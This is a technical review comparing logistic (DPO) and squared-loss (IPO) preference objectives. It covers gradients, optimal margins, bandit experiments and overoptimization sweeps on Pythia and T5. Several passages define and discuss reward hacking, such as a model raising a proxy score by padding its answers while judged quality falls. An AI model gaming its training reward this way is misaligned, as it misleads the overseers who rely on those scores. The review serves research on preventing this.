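# Overoptimization under squared-loss and logistic preference objectives: the empirical evidence

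## Preference losses, the reference model and overoptimization

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training that uses comparisons between responses. A person or another language model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training then raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well. Direct methods skip the reward model and minimize a single loss function on the stored comparisons.

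Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known preference loss, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO uses a logistic loss, which keeps falling as training pushes the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses further apart. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) argued that this invites overfitting and proposed Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), a squared loss that reaches its minimum at a finite separation and rises beyond it. We need experiments to tell whether the finite separation helps in practice, and some notation to read their results.

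### Preference pairs and the reference model

Each training example consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). A language model π gives each response a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*). Small changes in token probabilities therefore add up over a long response. If every token in a 200-token response becomes about 5% more likely, the log-probability of the whole response rises by roughly 10 nats (units of the natural logarithm).

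The reference model, π_ref, is the fine-tuned model from which preference training starts. Developers keep a frozen copy of it and measure the trained model's change against that copy. In the original DPO recipe, π_ref also wrote the responses that people compared. Public datasets often contain responses that π_ref did not write. For example, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that a pool of models including GPT-4 wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset.

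### From a reward to a log-ratio

RLHF and DPO start from the same objective. Given a reward r(x, y), find the model that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the responses y come from π itself. The KL divergence is the average, over those same responses, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the trained model moves away. The coefficient β sets the price of moving: a small β is weak regularization. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward model is accurate only near the responses it has seen, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

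The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal model shifts the reference probabilities towards high-reward responses. An extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7 when β = 1, and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, but Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model.

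DPO gets round Z(x) with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard account of how comparisons arise from hidden scores. It puts the probability that y_w beats y_l at σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal rewards give an even chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Only the difference in reward matters, and when one solves the formula for π* for r and subtracts, Z(x) cancels. What remains is the log-ratio margin:

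h = log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)].

π and π_ref are identical at the start of training, so h = 0 for every pair. At the optimum, βh equals the reward gap.

### Two losses in one family

DPO substitutes βh for the reward gap and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, which gives the loss −log σ(βh), averaged over the pairs.

Azar and colleagues kept the KL penalty, now with coefficient τ, but replaced the reward with the probability that a response beats another one drawn from the data. That probability cannot exceed 1, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward can grow without limit. Their derivation counts each pair in both orders, with a target for h of 1/τ in one order and 0 in the other. The two squared errors average to (h − 1/(2τ))² plus a constant.

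Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, showed that both losses belong to one family, the mean over pairs of g(βh) for some convex function g:

- DPO: g(z) = −log σ(z)
- IPO: g(z) = (z − 1)²

A third member, SLiC, uses the hinge function max(0, 1 − z) and appears in several of the same experiments. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) also uses a squared loss, but its target is the difference between the two responses' reward scores.

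The two ways of writing IPO need care. The form (βh − 1)² is zero at h = 1/β and the form (h − 1/(2τ))² is zero at h = 1/(2τ), so they agree when β = 2τ. The same number in the two notations gives target margins that differ by a factor of two:

| Coefficient | Target margin if it is β | Target margin if it is τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 nats | 50 nats |
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 5 nats |
| 1 | 1 nat | 0.5 nats |

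This difference in notation matters for any comparison "at the same setting". Azar and colleagues also write τ for DPO's coefficient, as do Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. If both coefficients are set to 0.1, IPO's target margin in their notation is half what it is in the notation of Tang and colleagues, while DPO stays the same. The two forms of the IPO loss also differ by a factor of β², because (βh − 1)² = β²(h − 1/β)². This factor does not change the target, but it changes the size of the training steps under plain gradient descent.

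IPO sets a finite target for the margin h, and its loss grows without limit as h moves away from that target in either direction. Because h is a difference, the target does not fix the probability of any single response. If the target is 10 nats, training can reach it by leaving the preferred response alone and cutting the log-probability of the rejected one by 10, or by cutting the log-probability of the preferred response by 20 and that of the rejected one by 30. The squared loss is zero in both cases, but cutting both responses frees probability that has to go to responses outside the pair. Calandriello and colleagues credit the quadratic loss with keeping the log-ratios near the reference, but they also warn that training on a fixed dataset can produce a model that picks responses outside the data while its loss stays low.

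### Overoptimization with and without a reward model

The term "overoptimization" comes from work on reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judgment with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized a language model against the proxies. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold score first rose and later fell. They used "overoptimization" to mean optimizing the proxy so far that the true objective gets worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) similarly defines it as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward.

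Reward hacking is closely related to overoptimization, and many papers use the two terms interchangeably. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. As restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a pair of reward functions is hackable if some change of policy raises the expected score under one and lowers it under the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them is constant. Almost any proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, so the definition cannot separate a good training loss from a bad one. For experiments, it is more useful to distinguish the two terms. Reward hacking is a rise in the optimized score through features that do not make responses better, such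 as padding. Overoptimization is a fall in quality, as measured by an independent judge, as optimization of the training objective continues. The two can occur separately, since a model can pad its answers without getting worse overall, or get worse by memorizing its training pairs without padding.

DPO and IPO have no separate proxy whose score could rise, so Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, call reward hacking "not well-defined" for direct methods. They instead test whether the win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 picks the trained model's summary over the one in the dataset, falls as KL divergence grows. Barla and colleagues describe the same problem over training time, with the loss still improving while the quality of generated text stalls or even drops below that of the initial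 model. Both descriptions depend on the gold judge, the evaluator that researchers treat as the truth, which in most of this literature is itself a language model.

Papers that report overfitting or overoptimization may have measured any of three things.

A model that separates its training pairs but does less well on held-out pairs is overfitting in the ordinary statistical sense. Researchers measure this by the held-out loss or by accuracy, the share of held-out pairs for which h is positive. Loss and accuracy can diverge. Under DPO, a held-out pair with βh = −10 has a loss of about 10, against 0.69 at the start of training, so a few confident mistakes can raise the average loss while accuracy stays the same. Under IPO, a correctly ordered pair with βh = 3 has the same loss as a wrongly ordered pair with βh = −1.

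Overoptimization can appear as worse generated text, measured by having a judge rate new responses from the model. Held-out scores predict these ratings poorly. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that accuracy on preference pairs had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Barla and colleagues call validation loss a loose proxy and advise against relying on it to decide when to stop training. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and Ying (2026) link DPO's loss to a form of preference accuracy but decline to treat that accuracy as a complete measure of the quality of generated responses.

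One sign of overoptimization is a proxy reward that rises while the gold judge's score falls. Detecting this requires both scores on the same generated text, so the test applies most directly to methods that train on explicit reward scores, such as REBEL. One can compute an implicit reward for DPO or IPO, β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], but it changes as the model changes, and a rise in it partly reflects how far the model has moved from the reference model.

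### The hypothesis and two ways to test it

The argument for a finite target starts from the sparsity of preference data. Suppose 80% of people would prefer one response to another, but the dataset holds only one label for that pair, so the observed preference is 100%. A Bradley-Terry model can match 100% only with an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability, whatever the coefficient on the KL penalty. Azar and colleagues add that RLHF suffers less from this because in practice its reward model underfits and never reaches the infinite gap. DPO loses that protection because it drops the reward model. A squared loss with a finite target would restore some of it.

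Applied to language models, the hypothesis is that a finite target keeps training from widening margins so far that quality falls. This requires that the target limit the margins on the training pairs, that smaller margins there keep the whole model closer to π_ref, and that staying closer preserve the quality of the text. The argument about labels supports only the first of these steps. Azar and colleagues experimented on toy problems with three or four possible responses and left language models to future work. Another weakness is that the target, 1/β, grows as regularization weakens. At β = 0.01 it is 100 nats, and the quality of the text may fall considerably before the margins get that large.

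One way to test the hypothesis is to train with each loss at the same β, on the same data and for the same number of steps, and compare the results. This answers the practical question of which loss suffers less from a badly chosen setting. It does not isolate the benefit of a finite target, because the same β does not regularize both losses equally. Tang and colleagues argue that the logistic loss needs a higher β than the squared loss to regularize as strongly. If IPO performs better at equal β, a DPO user might get the same result by raising β or stopping earlier.

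The other way to compare the losses is at equal KL divergence from the reference model. Researchers train with each loss at many values of β, save checkpoints along the way, and plot each checkpoint's score from the gold judge against its KL divergence. If the squared loss gives better text at the same divergence, the shape of the loss has an effect that tuning β cannot reproduce. If the curves coincide, the squared loss has only changed which setting reaches a given point. Researchers have to estimate the divergence from text sampled from the trained model, since neither loss contains a KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters only implicitly, through π_ref.

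Equal KL is also an imperfect basis for comparison. Gao and colleagues, in the reward-model study, advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because a model can drift in ways that leave its reward unchanged, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. They were comparing reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the highest-scoring one. DPO and IPO are much more alike, since both take gradient steps on the same stored pairs, so the objection probably applies less to them.

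## How the two losses act on the log-ratio margin

DPO and IPO both depend on a preference pair only through its log-ratio margin h. A training step on a single pair therefore moves the model's parameters along the same line under either loss, the line along which log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x) changes fastest. The derivative of the loss with respect to h determines the step's size and direction along that line. The two losses give steps of different sizes and, once h is large, opposite directions.

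### The two gradients

The derivative of log σ(z) is σ(−z), so for DPO

d/dh [−log σ(βh)] = −β σ(−βh) = −β / (1 + e^(βh)),

and for the squared loss

d/dh [(βh − 1)²] = 2β(βh − 1).

A negative derivative means that training widens the margin, and a positive one means that training narrows it. At β = 0.1 the values are:

| h (nats) | DPO | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | −0.099 | −1.2 |
| 0 | −0.050 | −0.2 |
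| 10 | −0.027 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.012 | +0.2 |
| 50 | −0.0007 | +0.8 |

DPO's derivative shrinks but never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin of a pair that the model already orders correctly, though much more slowly. If one pair's margin followed only its own gradient, it would need about 56 times as much training to reach 50 nats as to reach 10. Under the squared loss, the same margin would settle at 10 nats, and a margin of 50 would come back down. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, weakens DPO's slowdown because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a slowly shrinking gradient can still produce steps of nearly full size.

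The squared loss corrects wrongly ordered pairs more aggressively than DPO does. DPO's derivative never exceeds β in size, while the squared loss's derivative is unbounded. At h = −50, the squared loss pulls about twelve times as hard as DPO, so a few mislabelled pairs with large negative margins can dominate a batch.

The scale of the squared loss also varies between implementations. Azar and colleagues' algorithm multiplies (h − 1/(2τ))² by τ, so the derivative at h = 0 is −1 for every τ. Without the multiplier, that derivative is −1/τ, or −10 at τ = 0.1.

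### Where each loss has its minimum

Suppose that many people judge the same two responses and a share p of them prefer the first. Let h be the margin of the first response over the second. The average DPO loss is then

−p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh).

Its derivative is β(σ(βh) − p), which is zero when σ(βh) = p, that is, at

h = log[p/(1 − p)] / β.

The average squared loss is p(βh − 1)² + (1 − p)(βh + 1)². Its derivative is 2β(βh − (2p − 1)), which is zero at

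h = (2p − 1)/β.

At β = 0.1 the two minimizers are:

| Share p preferring the first response | DPO (nats) | Squared loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 13.9 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 46.0 | 9.8 |
| 0.999 | 69.1 | 9.98 |
| 1 | infinite | 10 |

When people disagree, DPO, like the squared loss, has a finite optimum and pulls back margins that overshoot it. But DPO's optimum grows rapidly as p approaches 1. Going from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds 23 nats to DPO's optimum and less than 0.2 to that of the squared loss. Azar and colleagues object to the log-odds because a tiny gain in a preference that is already almost unanimous counts for as much as a large gain near 50%.

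With one label per pair, the empirical p is always 1 for the response that won, so DPO's optimal margin is infinite. A few extra labels do not remove the problem. If 80% of people prefer the first response, three labels are unanimous 52% of the time and five labels 33% of the time.

An infinite optimum also requires that the model can order all the pairs correctly at once. If the data contain a cycle (a beats b, b beats c and c beats a), the three margins must sum to zero, so they cannot all grow. DPO's optimum is then zero for each margin. In language model datasets, most pairs have different prompts and responses, so such contradictions rarely limit the margins.

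The logistic loss can also have a finite optimum on single labels if each label is treated as correct with probability 1 − ε. This replaces p = 1 with p = 1 − ε, and at β = 0.1 the optimum becomes 22 nats for ε = 0.1 and 46 nats for ε = 0.01. Hugging Face's *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss*, a set of release notes for the training library TRL, lists a variant of this kind, cDPO, alongside IPO. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) reports that Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's authors, answered the IPO paper with a one-page note that defended DPO and proposed changes to its regularization. An advantage of IPO over plain DPO could therefore come from the finite optimum alone, and attributing it to the squared loss would require a comparison with cDPO.

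IPO also has a general bound. Calandriello and colleagues write its optimal policy as π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ), up to normalization. The win probability p(y ≻ μ) lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal margin between any two responses is at most 1/τ. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) claims that this bound resolves over-optimization in DPO. That claim is too strong, because the bound loosens as τ falls. At τ = 0.01 it allows the relative probability of two responses to change by a factor of about 10^43. The argument also concerns only the exact optimum, so it does not establish that generated text stays good as training approaches that optimum.

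### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues tested the theory on bandits, which are choice problems with a few options and no prompt. Each option represents a whole response.

The first case has two responses and a uniform reference policy, and y₁ is always preferred. The exact DPO optimum gives y₁ probability 1 for every τ. The exact IPO optimum gives it probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. So τ controls how far IPO moves from the reference policy, although at τ = 0.1 the IPO optimum is already close to DPO's.

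For the other cases, they trained a policy on sampled preferences. The policy had one adjustable score per response, and a softmax turned these scores into probabilities. They ran Adam for 18,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

The dataset D₁ = {(a, b), (b, c), (a, c)} labels each possible pair once, with the winner listed first. DPO converged to always choosing a at every τ tested, while IPO kept some probability on the other two responses when regularization was strong. One can check the IPO result by hand. The margin of a over c has to equal the margin of a over b plus that of b over c, so the three pairs cannot all reach the target T = 1/(2τ). The squared loss is smallest when the margins are 2T/3 for (a, b) and (b, c) and 4T/3 for (a, c). With a uniform reference, these margins give a, b and c probabilities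 of 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1. Tang and colleagues repeated the D₁ experiment with six losses at β = 1. The logistic loss and two others with similar tails converged to always choosing a, and the squared, truncated squared and hinge losses did not.

The next experiment concerns a response, c, that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO drives c's probability to zero regardless of τ, while under IPO it falls gradually as τ changes. However, the dataset they print, D₃ = {(a, b), (b, a)}, contains no comparison with c. On that dataset neither loss has any gradient on c's score, because the score cancels out of the margin between a and b, so both losses would leave c's probability at about a third. The reported curves make sense if c lost some comparison, which fits the paper's description of the scenario, but they do not follow from D₃ as printed.

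The last experiment uses a table of preference probabilities over four responses. The first three form a cycle: y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.99, y₂ beats y₃ with 0.75 and y₃ beats y₁ with 0.75. The fourth, y₄, beats each of the others with 0.75. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO picked y₄ and DPO picked y₁, which they attribute to the 0.99 skewing DPO's result. DPO's choice is hard to reconcile with its loss. If training draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the minimum of either loss gives a higher implicit reward to a response with a higher average win probability. When all four responses are sampled equally often, y₄ averages 0.69 and y₁ averages 0.50, so both losses should rank y₄ first. The reported disagreement probably has another cause, such as the way the experiment sampled its comparisons.

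The two-response case and D₁ are therefore the reliable part of the bandit evidence. They confirm that when the labels are consistent, DPO's coefficient does not affect the final policy, but IPO's does. In both cases, training could run until the policy converged, and the data included every response. Language model training usually meets neither condition.

### Similar near zero, different in the tails

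Tang and colleagues explain how much of the difference between the losses appears before convergence. Any smooth loss g(βh) is close to a quadratic when h is small:

g(βh) ≈ g(0) + g′(0)βh + ½ g″(0)β²h².

Because g′(0) is negative, the linear term rewards a wider margin. The quadratic term penalizes a margin of either sign and so holds the model near π_ref on the stored pairs. Completing the square turns the sum into a squared loss with coefficient

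β′ = β · g″(0)/|g′(0)|.

For the logistic loss, g′(0) = −1/2 and g″(0) = 1/4, so β′ = β/2. Early in training, DPO at β = 0.1 therefore behaves like IPO at β = 0.05, with an apparent target of 20 nats. Near p = 0.5, the minimizers above also differ by about a factor of two, with DPO's margin the larger.

The quadratic approximation holds over a fairly wide range. At β = 0.1 and h = 10, it gives a derivative of −0.025, against the true −0.027. At h = 20 it gives zero, while DPO's derivative is still −0.012. At h = 30 the quadratic would shrink the margin, but DPO would still widen it. A finite target therefore changes little until margins approach 2/β, which is 200 nats at β = 0.01. If training stops well before that point, comparing the two objectives mostly means comparing two squared losses with different coefficients.

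Beyond that range the tail of the loss decides what happens. The losses that Tang and colleagues studied compare as follows, with z = βh:

| Loss | g(z) | Coefficient of the matching squared loss near h = 0 | Effect on a margin well above 1/β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | −log σ(z) | β/2 | widens it, ever more slowly |
| Savage | 1/(1 + e^z)² | β/2 | widens it, ever more slowly |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | β | widens it, ever more slowly |
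| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − z) | none, as it has no curvature at zero | none |
| Truncated squared | max(0, 1 − z)² | β | none |
| Squared (IPO) | (z − 1)² | β | narrows it |

Two rows are useful as controls. The exponential loss matches the squared loss near zero but not further out. It converged to a single response in the bandit, and in the language model runs of Tang and colleagues it regularized about as weakly as the logistic loss when β was large. These results suggest that the weak regularization comes from the loss's shape far from zero. The truncated squared loss stops pushing the margin up once it reaches the target, but never pulls it back down. It behaved much like the full squared loss in the same experiments, so pulling the margin back may add little beyond stopping at the target.

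The tails also limit how closely adjusting β can match the two losses. Doubling DPO's β equalizes the regularization near h = 0, but no multiplier equalizes it everywhere, because when labels are consistent, no finite margin minimizes the DPO loss at any β.

The quadratic penalty differs from the KL penalty in the original objective because it measures the margin only on stored pairs. Tang and colleagues show that the two have the same gradient if the pairs come from the model currently in training, but can differ with a fixed dataset. In one small example, the reference policy was a mixture of three bell curves and the trained policy was a shifted copy of it. Both penalties were zero at no shift, but the squared penalty had other local minima at large shifts. Gradient descent could settle at one of these while the KL divergence remained large. The two penalties moved together when the trained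 policy was close to the reference.

### One target for every pair

In *Margin Adaptive DPO*, Rho (2025) objects to IPO mainly because its constant target ignores how strongly people prefer one response to the other. When the loss is written as (h − 1/(2β))², every pair has the target βh = 1/2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 1/2 corresponds to a 62% preference. IPO therefore pushes nearly tied responses further apart than their true reward gap warrants, and does not push responses far enough apart when one is clearly preferred.

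Rho's alternative, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data and uses it to estimate the gap for each pair. It then weights the DPO loss according to that estimate. For small gaps, the weighting makes the optimum of βh equal to the estimated gap multiplied by a factor c greater than 1. For large gaps, c falls below 1, which lowers the optimum.

Rho tested the method on Reddit post summaries with the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training made one pass over 97,712 human-labelled pairs, and Rho chose β from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for each method. Gemini 3 Flash compared summaries of 1,000 held-out posts in both orders, and a win counted only if Gemini picked the same summary both times. MADPO's net win rate (wins minus losses) was 64.8 to 68.0% against IPO and 30.9 to 35.0% against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature.

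In Rho's experiments, MADPO beat IPO by more than it beat DPO, which suggests that IPO did worse than DPO. However, Rho did not compare the two directly, and the evidence comes from one task and one model. Rho attributes IPO's result to overly rigid regularization. That explanation is doubtful if β was 0.01, where IPO's target margin would be 50 nats, but Rho does not state which β the tuning selected for IPO.

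Other results in the paper count against the half of the objection that concerns near ties. MADPO deliberately pushes near ties further apart than their estimated gap, and most of its gain came from doing so. With only this part switched on, its net win rate over the untrained model was 80 to 83%, compared with 48 to 52% with only the damping of clear pairs and 42 to 45% for DPO. If a constant target harms training, overshooting on near ties is probably not the reason.

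The objection also has a theoretical answer, which is that IPO distinguishes near ties from clear wins if the dataset contains the disagreement between labels. IPO applies its constant target to each label, so when several labels for a pair disagree, the optimal margin is (2p − 1)/β. At β = 0.1, that is 2 nats for a 60% preference and 9.8 nats for a 99% preference.

With a single label per pair, IPO has to get the strength of a preference from similar pairs. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between the pairs in a large group, each with a true preference of 80%. About 80% of the labels set a target margin of +10 nats for the better response and 20% set −10, so the model settles at the average of 6, which is (2p − 1)/β. DPO would settle at 13.9 on the same group. If the model has enough capacity to memorize each pair, this averaging no longer happens. IPO then pushes each margin to 10 nats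 in the direction of its label, right or wrong, while DPO pushes it toward infinity. DPO's target is therefore as uniform as IPO's on memorized single labels. Reward-regression losses such as REBEL avoid this uniformity by computing a separate target for each pair.

IPO's target margin is also the same however the reference model ranks the two responses. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the IPO loss trains the model's own log-ratio, log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)], toward the reference model's log-ratio plus 1/(2τ). If the reference model makes the rejected response 15 nats more likely than the preferred one and the target margin is 10 nats, IPO reaches zero loss while the rejected response is still 5 nats more likely. Lowering τ corrects more of these pairs but also raises the target for all the others.

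### Nats per response and nats per token

A target margin of 10 nats applies to whole responses, so the change it allows per token depends on response length. If all the change falls on one response, 10 nats over 40 tokens is 0.25 nats per token, which multiplies or divides each token's probability by about 1.28. Over 400 tokens, it is 0.025 nats per token, a factor of about 1.025. The same β therefore constrains each token much more tightly in a long response than in a short one.

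Some implementations divide each response's log-probability by its length before computing the margin, so the target is in nats per token. With a target of 1/(2β) and β = 0.1, this is 5 nats per token, or a factor of about 150 per token.

Training would rarely reach a margin of 5 nats per token. If the reference model gives the tokens of the preferred response an average log-probability of −1, that average can rise by at most 1 nat, because no probability exceeds 1. The average for the rejected response would then have to fall by at least 4 nats, which is 400 nats over 100 tokens. Well short of the target, the squared loss still pushes the margin up at close to its initial strength. IPO with log-ratios averaged over tokens therefore has a finite target but hardly limits the model in practice. A target equivalent to 10 nats over a 200-token response would be 0.05 nats per token, which requires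 β = 10.

TRL, which many preference-training experiments use, changed its IPO loss from sums to averages, probably in early 2024. The notes for TRL version 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, report that the developers "fixed issues with respect to IPO loss" and that results were consistent afterwards. On 11 March 2024, Argilla told readers to install TRL's development version to use IPO, "due to a discrepancy". Neither statement identifies the fault, so the link to the averaging is an inference. The developers' reason for preferring averages is also unclear.

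IPO's derivation uses the probability of the whole response, which corresponds to the sum over tokens. Averaging gives long and short responses the same target per token, but it needs a much larger β to regularize as strongly. A published result for "IPO at β = 0.1" can therefore refer to a target of 5 nats for the entire response or 5 nats for each token. Rho does not specify which version the MADPO experiments used. If they used averages, IPO's poor results could reflect too little regularization instead of too much.

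## Win rate against distance from the reference model

Two research groups have trained language models with both losses over a wide range of β and recorded the quality and KL divergence that each run reached. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, while Tang and colleagues tested more losses on a much smaller model. Their conclusions seem to conflict, because Rafailov and colleagues found IPO less prone to overoptimization, while Tang and colleagues found about the same tradeoff between quality and divergence for every loss. Most of the conflict disappears when we distinguish the value of β from the divergence that a run reaches, though the result for the largest model may be an exception.

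### The overoptimization curve

Both groups plotted their results in a format that Gao and colleagues introduced in the reward-model study. For models trained by reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d), with d = √KL.

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to their data. This β is unrelated to regularization strength, so the formulas below use b instead.

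Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d* = e^(α/b − 1), where the gain is b·d*. Dividing the formula by its peak value gives

R(d)/R(d*) = (d/d*)(1 − log(d/d*)).

All curves of this kind therefore have the same shape. The two constants only determine where the peak lies and how high it is.

| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain, relative to the peak |
|---|---|
| one quarter | 85% |
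| one half | 95% |
| equal | 100% |
| 2 times | 92% |
| 4 times | 61% |
| 7.4 times | 0% |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. A run that ends anywhere between half and twice the best divergence keeps more than 90% of the gain in win rate. At larger divergences the gain shrinks quickly, and at 7.4 times the best divergence the model is no better than when it started.

The formula is an empirical fit, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the starting model because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Best-of-n sampling needed a different formula, d(α − bd).

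Gao and colleagues also varied an explicit KL penalty during reinforcement learning, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the gold score level off earlier but did not change the score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as early stopping. They warn that this result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. If it holds more widely, it gives some reason to doubt that a finite target margin would improve the curve, because even a direct penalty did not, and the target restrains KL divergence only indirectly, through the stored pairs.

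### The Pythia sweep

Rafailov and colleagues trained three open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first taught each model to summarize Reddit posts by supervised fine-tuning on the TL;DR dataset. They then trained it for one pass over 92,000 pairs of summaries, using each of three losses (DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC) at each of seven values of β, for a total of 63 runs. At four checkpoints during each run and again at the end, the model summarized 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset, with the two shown in random order.

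With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. In runs with a large KL budget (those least constrained by β), the win rate often peaked after a quarter of the data and then declined while the divergence kept rising. With batches of 128 pairs, a quarter of the data is about 180 steps, so these models peaked only about 30 steps after the 150-step learning rate warmup ended.

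Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curve using win rate in place of the gold score. The formula had half the root-mean-square error of a quadratic in KL divergence. However, a quadratic in d = √KL did about as well as the formula, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as √KL increases, but do not favour the formula over that quadratic. The formula also gives a win rate of zero at d = 0, although the reference model wins some of its comparisons.

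DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO generally reached a lower KL divergence at the same β and seemed less prone to overoptimization. The 1B model moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones, and its win rate began to decline almost immediately, regardless of the loss. The 6.9B model overoptimized less, and with IPO it showed "little to no over-optimization behavior".

The effect of model size differs from what Gao and colleagues found with separate reward models. They optimized policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model, and both peaked at almost the same divergence, but larger reward models led to better gold scores. The findings probably differ because a model trained with DPO or IPO is also its own implicit reward model, so going from Pythia 1B to 6.9B enlarges both the policy and the reward model.

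With 256 test prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 3.1 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about 6 points each way. Picking the best of several checkpoints also biases the peak upward. If five checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 3.6 points above the average, and later checkpoints would appear to show a decline. The hump recurs across losses and model sizes, so it does not depend on any single checkpoint. The absence of a decline in IPO's 6.9B runs is less certain, because a fall of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

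Rafailov and colleagues repeated the sweep with Google's Gemma 2 2B model on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. The hump appeared again, so it is not specific to Pythia or summarization. In this replication they tested only DPO and SLiC, not IPO.

### The six-loss sweep

Tang and colleagues followed the design of the reward-model study more closely. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the same kind of summarization data and treated its judgments as the truth. They used it to relabel all the training pairs and later to judge the trained models. A drop in win rate therefore cannot come from disagreement between the labeller and the judge, as it could in the Pythia sweep, where people had labelled the pairs and GPT-4 Turbo judged the results.

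Tang and colleagues tested the same six losses as in their bandit experiment, using nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 and two constant learning rates. They trained for 20,000 steps and evaluated a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, so a full grid would contain 108 runs and 1,080 checkpoints. If this sweep used the batch size of 32 that they report for a companion experiment, each run saw 640,000 pairs, or about seven passes over a dataset the size of the one in the Pythia sweep.

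The trained model was a T5, an older Google design. Tang and colleagues give its size as 110 million parameters, but put the "large-sized" T5 models in the companion experiment at 700 million. Either size would make it smaller than the smallest Pythia model.

The opponent was a strong policy trained directly against the gold preference model with newly sampled responses, so win rates were low, at no more than about 14%. The 256 evaluation prompts came from the training set, so the experiment measured quality on posts the model had already trained on.

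For all six losses, the win rate again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The curves looked alike, with similar peak win rates at similar divergences. For the logistic loss, Tang and colleagues also separated the checkpoints by β. At β = 0.01 the model easily reached a large divergence and a poor win rate, while at β = 100 it stayed so close to its starting point that it rarely reached the best win rate. The points for neighbouring values of β formed one curve, which suggests that changing either β or the number of training steps can produce the same divergence and win rate.

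The squared and truncated squared losses worked best at β of about 1, and most of the others at about 10. The direction of this difference agrees with the theory, since the logistic loss regularizes less strongly at the same β. Near h = 0, however, the quadratic approximation predicts only a factor of two for the logistic loss and no difference for the exponential loss, so a factor of ten for both would have to come largely from the tails. The experiment is weaker evidence for the size of the difference than for its direction, because it tested only β = 5 between 1 and 10, and Tang and colleagues elsewhere put the best β for the logistic loss at about 1.

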